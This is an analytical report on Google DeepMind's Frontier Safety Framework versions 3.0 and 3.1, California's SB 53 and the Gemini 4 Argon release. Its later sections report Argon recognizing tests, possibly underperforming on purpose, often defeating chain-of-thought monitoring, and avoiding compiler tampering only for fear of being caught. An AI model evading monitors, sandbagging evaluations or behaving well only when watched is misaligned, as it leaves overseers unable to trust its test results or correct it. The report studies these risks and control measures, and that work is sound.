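Version 3.0 is more specific than the earlier promise to test models "regularly". Google now assesses risk for the first external deployment of every new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance. It also replaced "general availability" in the approval rule with "external deployments", so a governance body must approve the safety case for a model at a CCL before it reaches any outside users, whatever Google calls the release. This roughly meets the parliamentarians' first demand. Google did not meet the other two, since it gave no timetable for publishing reports and did not promise to name testers.

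The approval rule also covers internal use, for the first time since Google dropped its earlier measures against internal misuse. If Heron could do the work of an AI research team, Google would need an approved safety case before a "large scale" internal deployment as well as before any release. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the danger of internal use in May 2024, and the new rule addresses it well for models that reach a machine learning CCL. But Google did not define "large scale" or extend the rule to models that reach any other CCL.

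The gap matters most for misalignment. Flynn and colleagues presented version 3.0 as an expansion in this area, which is true for AI research models, because their safety cases must now consider whether the model itself might be misaligned. But the section on misalignment is headed "Exploratory Approach", and Google calls it "illustrative only", although iTnews reported that Google had moved beyond exploratory measures. Google removed the step-by-step safety arguments of version 2.0 and wrote only that it "may" apply an automated monitor in high-stakes internal uses. A model that was good at deception but mediocre at AI research would therefore face weaker written rules than before. Google later merged the two domains in version 3.1.

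Version 3.0 also contains Google's first explicit criteria for accepting a risk. If a model reaches no CCL, Google considers its severe risk acceptable. If a model reaches one, Google may release it once safeguards have reduced the risk to an "appropriate" level, and may develop it further if its weights are adequately secured. At Seoul, the companies had promised to define intolerable risk, and this was the closest Google had come to doing so.

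It isn't very close, because the reasoning is circular. To decide whether a risk is at an appropriate level, Google considers, among other things, whether safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. Google also introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so a model might qualify in some other way. The word "pause", which Google had kept in a weakened form in version 2.0, does not appear in version 3.0. The new version only implies a halt to development, and only for a model whose weights Google could not protect well enough.

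Version 3.0 improved on version 2.0 by removing a statement that Google's own adoption of the protocols might depend on what other companies did. Google now writes that some safeguards benefit society only if everybody adopts them, which is a claim about their effect and does not excuse Google from applying them. The security rules keep a narrower exception that still lets Google settle for matching other companies.

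Version 3.0 is less specific about accountability, however. Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan, while version 3.0 leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Practice may not have changed, since the Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed Deep Think's safety case only seven weeks earlier, but outsiders now have less information about who approved a release. The GovAI reviewer later complained that Google did not say in version 3.1 when outside experts would take part. The same is true of version 3.0, which states only that Google "may" involve them.

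### The manipulation threshold

A model reaches the new manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of people's interactions with it, in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and severe harm could reasonably result. This excludes a model that talks one person into a bad purchase, because the effect isn't systematic and the stakes are low. It also seems to exclude a model that writes propaganda for people who never interact with it, although most people would think of that danger first.

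Flynn and colleagues wrote that the threshold puts into practice Google's research on the mechanisms that drive manipulation by generative AI. In work published in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers distinguished rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which exploits their biases or misleads them, and asked which features of a chatbot make manipulation more likely. The distinction is necessary because a good doctor also changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Even earlier, Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for persuasion, but it left the subject out of version 1.0 of the framework.

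Measuring a model's ability to manipulate people is harder than defining it. Researchers can test whether talking to a model changes people's opinions more than reading something else on the same subject, but nobody has a good way to decide how large a change in a study predicts severe harm outside it. Google called the research "nascent" and marked the CCL as exploratory. It recommended only level 2 security because manipulation causes harm more slowly than an attack and society has some defenses against it. Unlike the misalignment thresholds, this one comes with the full rules on safety cases and approval. Google later included a section on harmful manipulation in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

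### Google's reasons, and the European code

Flynn and colleagues attributed the changes to work with outside experts, lessons from applying the earlier versions, and evolving best practice in the field. The explanation about lessons from earlier versions fits the record well. In May, Google had found that it could not directly test one of its machine learning CCLs, and in August it had applied safeguards before it knew whether a model had reached a threshold. Version 3.0 allows for both situations.

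DeepMind wasn't simply following best practice when it set the manipulation threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI had stopped assessing its models for persuasion and manipulation before release, according to iTnews, though it would still monitor them for manipulation afterwards.

A better explanation is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in the summer of 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four severe risks that signatories must address: harmful manipulation, CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Signatories are also expected to identify risks, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable. Version 3.0 has the same three steps in the same order, and Google uses the terms "systemic risk" and "post-market monitoring", which come from the AI Act.

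Google does not mention the code, which it had signed, in the framework or the announcement, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. Given the earlier research, the code probably did not create Google's interest in manipulation. It did give the company a reason to turn an exploratory topic into a formal threshold that September, even though researchers had not settled how to measure it.

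The parliamentarians' letter is less likely to have influenced version 3.0, which Google published only 24 days later. Preparation for European law could also explain the wider rule on external deployments.

Kavukcuoglu was appointed 103 days before version 3.0, early enough to have influenced it, but nothing in the text suggests that he did. His new job was to get models into products faster, but the release rules became stricter for new models and for "experimental" ones. Flynn, who ran security, signed the announcement, but version 3.0 did not change the recommended security levels, the part of the framework closest to his job.

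## October 2025 to April 2026: new legal duties, and version 3.1

A week after Google published version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, California made such documents compulsory for large AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Version 3.0 remained Google's current framework for the law's first 106 days, until Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

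### What California requires

SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk. AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, by carrying out a cyber attack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

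A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment and internal governance. The law sets no minimum standard for most of these subjects, so a company with weak rules can comply by describing them accurately and following them.

The company must also review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, it must normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also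 protects employees who assess such risks and report concerns. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, gave Google as an example of an affected company.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI risk organization SaferAI. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, but it gives Google a legal reason to prefer vague wording. In 2024 Google risked only embarrassment if it broke a promise in its framework.

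The duty to publish results at release would have mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 exempts giving a model to others primarily to develop or evaluate it, but it would be hard to argue that an "experimental" release to hundreds of millions of people was primarily for that purpose.

Google had improved its practice before the law took effect. It published a framework report with Gemini 3 in late 2025. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the UK AI Security Institute had early access to the model, which it did not have for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and names three independent evaluators.

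California regulates through company frameworks, and the European code that Google signed in 2025 also relies on them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts New York's RAISE Act and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on publishing such frameworks.

### Which provisions answer the law

Google did not give a legal reason for version 3.1. In a two-sentence note added to their September 2025 announcement, Flynn and colleagues said the new Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) would help Google spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". The framework's only reference to SB 53 is a link to Anthropic's page about its SB 53 compliance framework, in a footnote listing other companies' policies. The footnote in version 3.0 did not have this link. The drafters evidently knew about the law, but the link doesn't show why they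 revised the framework.

A comparison of the two versions with the law's ten subjects is more informative.

| Subject in SB 53 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practice | Links to other policies, RAND's security levels | Much the same |
| Thresholds, possibly in several tiers | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) | CCLs and TCLs |
| Safeguards based on test results | For models at a CCL | Also for models at a TCL |
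| Review before release or extensive internal use | Release, plus large-scale internal use at the machine learning CCLs | Release, plus high-risk internal use at the machine learning and stealth thresholds |
| Outside assessors | Where appropriate or needed | Much the same |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a model is substantially modified | Yearly update, no test for "substantial modification" | Yearly review, and such a test |
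| Protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders | Mainly theft | Theft, tampering and insiders |
| Critical safety incidents | Monitoring after release | Also mentions detecting, responding to and reporting incidents |
| Internal governance | No separate section | A short section |
| Risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight | Monitoring that Google "may" apply | Periodic assessments once a model reaches the stealth TCL |

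Several of the changes follow the law's wording. Google added references to "unauthorized modification" of weights and "substantial modification" of a model, both close to phrases in SB 53. In version 3.0, it had promised to update the framework at least once a year. It now promises only to review it that often, which is all that California requires.

Other details fit this explanation less well. The law refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company, which is closer to the "large scale" of version 3.0 than to the "high-risk" of version 3.1. Google also added little on outside assessors, although the law specifically covers them. And California allows tiered thresholds but doesn't require them, so Google chose to add the TCLs.

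Some of the revision may owe more to Europe. Google renamed its section on risk acceptance criteria "Risk Acceptance Determination", which is also a heading in a template framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the European code. But Google also removed the European term "systemic risk" from the section on updates. The law is a good explanation for the passages on governance, incidents and tampering, but Google has not confirmed that it was the reason for them.

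Anthropic separated legal compliance from its voluntary policy more explicitly. It wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it thinks companies should do. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, OpenAI also published a separate document, while Google appears to have kept everything in one.

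The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes Google's choice. With one document, outsiders don't have to work out which promises are legally binding. The disadvantage is that a company may write more cautiously when any sentence might lead to a fine. In version 3.0, Google said it believed its process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. Version 3.1 has the same sentence without "reliably". SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Google may well have deleted the word for legal reasons, though the edit could also be a coincidence.

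### The six changes in the log

Version 3.1 is the first to include a log of its changes, of which there are six:

1. Google introduced TCLs for CBRN risks, with a process for reducing and accepting those risks.
2. It merged the exploratory misalignment domain into a combined domain with machine learning research, and set out a process for the TCL there.
3. It raised the recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation CCLs to level 2+.
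4. It gave more detail on how it manages risk.
5. It described its internal governance.
6. It added a glossary.

The log is useful. Stelling and colleagues had complained in December 2025 that without change logs and reasons, outsiders couldn't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakened commitments. Google gives a reason in the log only for level 2+, which is meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. That reason and the note about TCLs are nearly all the justification Google published. SB 53 does not specify how detailed a justification must be.

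Rijo (2026) notes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the log mentions CBRN "TCLs" although the framework defines only one. He also treats the last three changes as editorial, which is fair for the glossary, but the extra detail on risk management changes some of the rules.

| Situation | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google improves a model it has already assessed | Reassess after new abilities or a material gain in performance | Reassess only if the gain could also undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | Looser |
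| Google gives a new model to a few trusted testers | Assess it first | May skip the assessment if the risk would be acceptable even at a TCL or CCL | Looser, but only for low-risk releases |
| A model passes an alert threshold but is far from the CCL | May add further assessments | May move the alert threshold | Looser |
| Staff use a model that has reached a machine learning CCL | Approval for large-scale use | Approval for high-risk use | Mixed |

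The last change could make the rule looser or stricter, depending on how a model is used. Thousands of employees using Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, to summarize meetings would be a large-scale use but probably not a high-risk one. Google's glossary counts using it to build security systems as high-risk, even if only five engineers are involved. The new rule is better targeted, provided Google recognizes the dangerous uses.

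Google also explains in version 3.1 why it does not require approval for internal use of a model that has reached only a misuse threshold. It believes its existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to stop employees from misusing such a model.

### The stealth threshold

The stealth and situational awareness TCL covers a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to put human control at risk. For example, such a model might detect that it is being tested or identify which of its actions people check.

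The definition is almost word for word that of instrumental reasoning level 1 in version 3.0. Google called that level an "illustrative" CCL and set no rules for accepting the risk. It now treats the same ability as a risk of significant but not severe harm, and has set rules for it. In Google's scheme, misalignment risks begin at the TCL and may become severe when a model can also speed up or automate AI research.

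Google has committed to more than it did before, although the demotion looks odd because a serious loss of human control does not sound like a lesser harm. Once Heron reaches the TCL, staff must periodically assess the risk that it is misaligned, including in high-risk internal uses. They must consider what it can do, how it tends to behave and how well Google can defend against it. If the remaining risk of internal use is unacceptable, Google "will" add safeguards such as monitoring Heron's chain of thought, whereas version 3.0 used the word "may".

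Google can accept Heron's risk if it concludes that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if it judges Heron very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second judgment is difficult to support for a model at this threshold, because a model that can tell when people are testing it may behave well for that reason. Staff would need other evidence, such as records of Heron's behavior in ordinary work.

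Google also dropped instrumental reasoning level 2, which covered models that can undermine control even while their outputs are monitored. The general rule still covers part of this danger, since a monitor that Heron can evade shouldn't count as an effective safeguard. But the rule on safeguards applies only to outside release and high-risk internal use, and Google could keep training such a model as long as its weights were adequately protected.

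The GovAI reviewer calls this "arguably the most important TCL to get right" and finds it vague, because Google does not explain which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Google has relevant tests and ran them on Gemini 3 Pro, but the framework sets no passing score. By October 2026 this omission mattered in practice, because Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the TCL.

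### What level 2+ adds

In version 3.0, Google recommended RAND's security level 2 for the three misuse CCLs. Its examples of level 2 measures were standard security practices: controls on who can access the model, physical security, strong authentication, secure storage, and systems for finding weaknesses and responding to suspicious activity.

Level 2+ starts from there. Besides the protections against insiders and the round-the-clock response described earlier, Google lists three measures that it may take:

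- Staff review training data for signs of tampering, since a saboteur could corrupt a model through its data without ever touching the weights.
- Systems process files and other inputs from untrusted sources in a sandbox, an isolated environment, so that a malicious file can't spread an attack.
- Red teams imitate well-funded attackers, including the organized hacking groups that security specialists call advanced persistent threats.

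The reviewer welcomes the change, especially the attention to insiders. But the change may partly describe measures Google already had. Rohin Shah had mentioned some of them in 2024, and version 3.1 lists background checks both as an existing control and as an addition to level 2. Publishing existing measures in the framework is still worthwhile, because it makes them harder for Google to drop quietly.

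Although the level is now higher, the CBRN section still contains Google's old argument for stopping at level 2, which is that the people who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it.

### How a model can pass with weaker security

A model at a misuse CCL must have adequate safeguards on its use before external release, and adequate security for its weights even for further development.

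Suppose Heron has reached the cyber CCL, for which Google recommends level 2+, but its weights are protected only at level 2. Google has no dedicated insider-risk team watching the people with access, and no red team has tested its defenses against a well-funded attacker. Heron can still meet the security condition in two ways.

Google can compare Heron's security with that of similar models elsewhere. If two competitors protect equally capable models at level 2 and Heron is also at level 2, Google may judge its security adequate without finding out whether level 2 would stop a likely thief. If a third competitor uses level 3, the rule does not settle whether Google should match the strongest company, the weakest or the average. Google would also need reliable information about its competitors' security, which companies have good reasons to keep secret.

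Google's reasoning for this exception is that Heron adds little danger if thieves can steal something just as good elsewhere. But the added danger isn't always small when Heron's security matches its competitors'. Suppose, as in the earlier example of five companies, that each model has a 20% chance of being stolen and the thefts are independent. With two competitors, the chance that at least one model is stolen is already 36%. Adding Heron raises it to about 49% at level 2, but only to about 39% if level 2+ cuts Heron's own chance to 5%. Google's reasoning works better if thieves all go after the easiest target, because a third equally weak target would then make little difference.

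Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors, as Google also does when it judges safeguards, could let standards weaken collectively over time. The exception also undercuts level 2+, since Google can fall back to level 2 if its competitors are at that level.

The other exception is for open release. Suppose Google wants to publish Heron's weights so that hospitals and small companies can use it to find flaws in their own software. There is little point in guarding weights that anyone will soon be able to download, so Google can accept the weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks.

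Heron would still have to meet the condition on safeguards, because publishing the weights is a form of outside release. This is hard for an open model to do, because Google can't control what people do with their own copies. Heron should therefore normally fail.

It might pass if another company had already released a comparable model with weak safeguards, because Google may then conclude that Heron adds little risk. The open-release exception is therefore most useful to a company that isn't the first to release a dangerous capability. If Google made a mistake, it couldn't recall the weights.

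Both exceptions were already in version 3.0, in nearly the same words. But in version 3.1 Google made the surrounding rule look stricter by dropping the words "for example", which had left room for a model to qualify in ways the rule didn't state.

The security condition is still open-ended. Google may "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example by matching other companies. Version 3.1 adds a second example, "mitigations already in place", so Google could accept Heron's level 2 protection on its own judgment even if every competitor had stronger protection.

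The condition on safeguards improved. Google removed the circular reasoning in version 3.0 and now considers how effective the safeguards are, but it still has not defined an acceptable risk.

### What reviewers thought

The GovAI reviewer, writing in a personal capacity, calls version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement", mainly because of the TCLs. Earlier versions mostly tied safeguards to severe harm, and the TCLs start the process earlier. The reviewer thinks other companies should copy this if they don't already do something similar. The reviewer also finds the five-step risk management process easier to follow, but notes that Anthropic has promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions and that Google has made no equivalent promise.

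Stelling and colleagues judged the industry much more harshly. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure what companies have put in writing, which may differ from what they do.

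The study came out four months before version 3.1, but several of its criticisms still apply. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Google still uses both words, and has added "significant". Under the numerical threshold in California's SB 53, an attack that killed 30 people and caused little damage would not count as a catastrophe, but a reader of version 3.1 can't tell whether Google would call it significant or severe.

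They also checked whether companies had an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Three other companies mentioned something similar, but Google did not. Google names no such person in the governance section of version 3.1.

### People and groups

There appears to be no public record of a change in who led Google DeepMind's safety and responsibility groups, or in where those groups sat in the organization, between October 2025 and April 2026. Google does not announce every internal move, so a change may have gone unannounced. Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan, who had signed the announcement of version 3.0, were still named on it when Google added a note about version 3.1. Because the post was an old one, their names are little evidence of who held which job in April.

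David Silver, a longtime DeepMind researcher, left in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. The article does not describe him as a safety leader or link his departure to the framework.

Google described some of its decision-making bodies in its progress report that month. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. Google did not say when it set up either body, so neither is evidence of a structural change in these months.

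## May to December 2026: a new head, and the responsibility team's move to Global Affairs

After publishing version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google changed the organization that applies the framework but not the rules themselves. On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Later that month, news came out that Google would move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people who assess Gemini's risks, to Global Affairs. About four weeks after the move, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Google's assessors could not rule out that the model was approaching three of the framework's thresholds.

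### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior Google DeepMind researchers, later signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to reconsider. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the signers feared autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products.

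The framework does not cover a contract like this one, because the Pentagon uses Gemini with Google's agreement. The contract could still weaken some of the framework's safeguards. Google limits misuse partly by monitoring use and suspending accounts, and it is unclear how much of either it can do on a classified network.

Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and said the contract had prompted his decision. He wrote publicly that he had argued against it internally for months without success, and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Another research scientist, Andreas Kirsch, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In May, a group of London staff had begun campaigning for union recognition, the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily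 and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.

Turner is the only safety researcher known to have left over Google's conduct in these months. He objected to a contract that the framework does not govern, so his departure is not evidence that Google had started testing its models less carefully.

### Hassabis hands over

Pichai and Hassabis announced the change of leadership in two notes to staff, which Google published together as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice-president of Google DeepMind, in charge of Gemini development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. He reports to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive of the unit.

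Jeff Dean's departure became public the same day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other well-known Google researchers joined him, and Alphabet invested. Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company had more freedom to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

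Google and its staff explained the change differently. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI", and Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute the change to any delay in releasing its models.

The employees who spoke to Nolan talked mostly about those delays. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, and by early August it had missed three deadlines. Three engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding ability, and one dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. One engineer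 said Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg", and another described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

Some employees also described Hassabis as absent. A Google spokesperson replied that he was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited California.

Nolan's account relies on three current employees and one former employee, all unnamed, but it does not conflict with Google's. Hassabis may have wanted the new job, and Pichai may have been glad to put someone else in charge of shipping Gemini. Pichai's note supports this reading, since it said the company had to "continue to move fast" and was focused on the areas where it needed to improve. Neither Google nor the staff gave safety as a reason.

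Neither note mentioned a safety or responsibility team, and neither did Hassabis's memo about the 2023 merger. Hassabis wrote only that it was critical to get the next steps towards AGI right.

The change may have had less practical effect than the headlines suggested. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while", and an engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. But Hassabis was among the people Google credited with leading the first two versions of the framework, and he no longer runs the unit that has to follow it. Before August, disputes between the people building Gemini and the people testing it could go to him. They now go to Kavukcuoglu, whose main task is to build Gemini, with only Pichai above him.

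Three engineers also thought that the lab would lose some of its independence from Google without its own chief executive. The spokesperson disputed this and said that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Within three weeks, Google was preparing to move the responsibility team out of Google DeepMind.

### The responsibility team moves

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the transfer in late August, after reviewing the internal email that announced it. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item, summarizes her article, and several other accounts are also based on it. According to DIGITIMES, the transfer was part of a wider reorganization in early September.

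The team runs chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests on Google's models, so it is important to the framework's CBRN thresholds. It also studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. That work is relevant to the manipulation threshold, although a chatbot can harm a lonely user without changing anyone's beliefs about a high-stakes matter.

The accounts describe only Helen King's responsibility team as moving. The AGI safety team, which studies misalignment, appears to have stayed in Google DeepMind. Some members of King's team asked to transfer to research groups.

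If the AGI safety team did stay, the new boundary runs roughly between the two halves of version 3.1, one on misuse and the other on machine learning research and misalignment. Suppose Google is about to assess Heron, the invented model from earlier sections. People in Global Affairs would test whether Heron helps with a bioweapon, and people in Google DeepMind would test whether it can evade oversight. If the second group finds that Heron can tell when someone is testing it, the first group has to ask whether Heron held back on the biology questions. Colleagues in one unit might settle that in an afternoon, but two organizations need a way to share such findings quickly.

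Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them less insight into what the Gemini teams were building. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower support organization Blueprint for Free Speech, also describes a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

The argument about independence is less one-sided than the objections suggest. Testers who move to Global Affairs no longer work for the unit whose launches they might delay, so they may find it easier to report bad news about Gemini. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to separate assessors from developers supports such an arrangement. But Global Affairs has its own interest in the results, because its staff try to persuade governments, including those writing rules for AI, that Google can be trusted. A finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon could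 make that harder.

The worry about access seems stronger. A model changes constantly during training, and people who work near its developers hear early that a new version is suddenly much better at chemistry. Testers elsewhere may hear only when somebody remembers to tell them, so they can fall behind even if nobody hides anything. Pichai made the same point in 2024, when he moved a different group, the Responsible AI teams, into Google DeepMind.

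According to Darth Sahara, whose account came through the business site Quartz, King took up computing power, headcount, access to models and outside publication in connection with the move. All four affect how useful the team's tests are. Testers need computing power because a test that uses little of it can miss a danger that a larger test finds. They also need enough people to interpret the results, and access to models early enough that a bad result can still delay a launch. Publishing lets outsiders check the methods. Google appears not to have released figures on the team's staff or computing power since the move, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team has kept the resources it had.

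The transfer and the change of leadership came about a month apart and were probably part of the same reshuffle. There seems to be no public account of who proposed the transfer, so attributing it to Kavukcuoglu would be a guess.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and withheld it from the public. A set of vetted cyber defenders received it first, and Google gave the US government early access. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried an AFP report. Google listed four kinds of protection it had to strengthen before a wide release, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported:

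- defenses against people who misuse the model
- resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads
- monitoring for misalignment
- stronger sandboxes.

The wider release came about two weeks later. On 13 October, Google published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The full safety report is also dated October.

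That report is 217 pages long. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published eighteen months earlier, had only one line on framework tests. Google published the Argon report at about the time of the wide release, whereas the public had been using 2.5 Pro for more than a month before any framework results appeared.

Google wrote that it had evaluated Argon "as outlined in the Framework". This must mean version 3.1, or something very close to it, because one of the three thresholds Google could not rule out was the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness, which first appeared in that version. The other two were Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for cyber attacks and CBRN weapons. For CBRN, Google limited its concern to biological information that Argon might supply to someone planning an attack.

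### How close Argon came

According to the executive summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, Google could not rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" these thresholds. "Unmitigated" fits the framework, which defines a CCL by what a model could do without safeguards. "Approaching" is harder to interpret. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google distinguished between a model that has passed the alert threshold and one that Google cannot rule out having reached the CCL, and the wording for Argon mixes the two. Google would need a response plan if Argon had only passed the alert threshold, but a safety case and approval before any outside release if it might have reached a CCL. Mowshowitz found Google's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

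Google's response was substantial on either reading. It filtered dangerous material out of the training data and trained Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyber attacks or CBRN weapons. While people use the model, automated classifiers check for misuse, some by examining the model's internal activity. After launch, Google looks for signs of deliberate misuse and acts against the accounts involved. It also built a system that monitors the reasoning and actions of AI agents, with a team to respond to alerts. Google treats this monitoring as a second line of defense, meant to limit the damage if training fails to give a model the right aims.

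Google doesn't deserve all the credit for Argon's phased release. Anthropic had already restricted its most advanced model to a small number of trusted organizations, and in June the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend publicly released models. The government then set up the voluntary vetting process that Google joined. A company without its own framework could reasonably have chosen the same release plan.

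### The version without guardrails

The trusted defenders got Argon without its cyber guardrails, so that they could use its full ability to find and fix security flaws. Google's internal teams got the same version. Those guardrails were the safeguards most relevant to the cyber CCL, and without them Google relied mainly on having chosen these users well.

This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but the protection weakens as the group grows. By November, 650 partners were working with Google in its Fairwind Program, which gives selected organizations early access, though it isn't clear how many of them received the unguarded version. If all 650 did, and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious leak or misuse, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰, or about 48%. If better vetting cut each partner's risk to 1 in 10,000, that chance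 would fall to about 6%. Version 3.1 lets staff consider the number of users when judging the remaining risk, but it doesn't limit that number.

Argon's internal use falls under a different rule. Version 3.1 does not require approval for internal use of a model that has reached only a misuse threshold.

### Tests that Argon could recognize

Argon was much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognize that it was being tested. Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. The CBRN part of Google's report includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge would look safer than it is, and the alert thresholds depend on scores that reflect the model's real abilities.

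Google's main protection against a scheming model is to read its chain of thought. Argon's is readable by default, but Argon could often defeat this monitoring when it had a reason to. It then did worse on hard tasks, which partly supports Shah and Farquhar's argument for such monitoring, that a model cannot do difficult work without writing its reasoning down. The result is still worrying. Argon's poorer performance on hard tasks is a reason to think it would have fallen short of the framework's threshold for models that can undermine human control even while someone monitors their outputs, but Google removed that threshold in version 3.1 in April.

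Google says it avoids training Argon directly against its monitors. If training penalized a model whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning, the model could learn to avoid the penalty either by stopping the bad behavior or by leaving it out of its reasoning.

Mowshowitz also quoted Argon's reasoning about whether to tamper with a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. Argon decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason applies only when the model expects researchers to find out. Version 3.1 lets Google accept the risk of a model at the stealth threshold if Google judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Good behavior by a model that reasons this way is weak evidence for that judgment.

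### Argon and AI research

Google also assessed how far AI had taken over the work of Google DeepMind. It reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Both findings can be true. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 70% + 6% = 76% of its former time, so research speeds up only about 1.3 times. Even if coding took no time, research would speed up only about 1.4 times. The overall pace could rise quickly once AI could also choose and interpret experiments. The framework's acceleration threshold concerns the overall pace, so Google has to keep measuring all of the work, including the parts that AI does badly.

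### Who ran the tests

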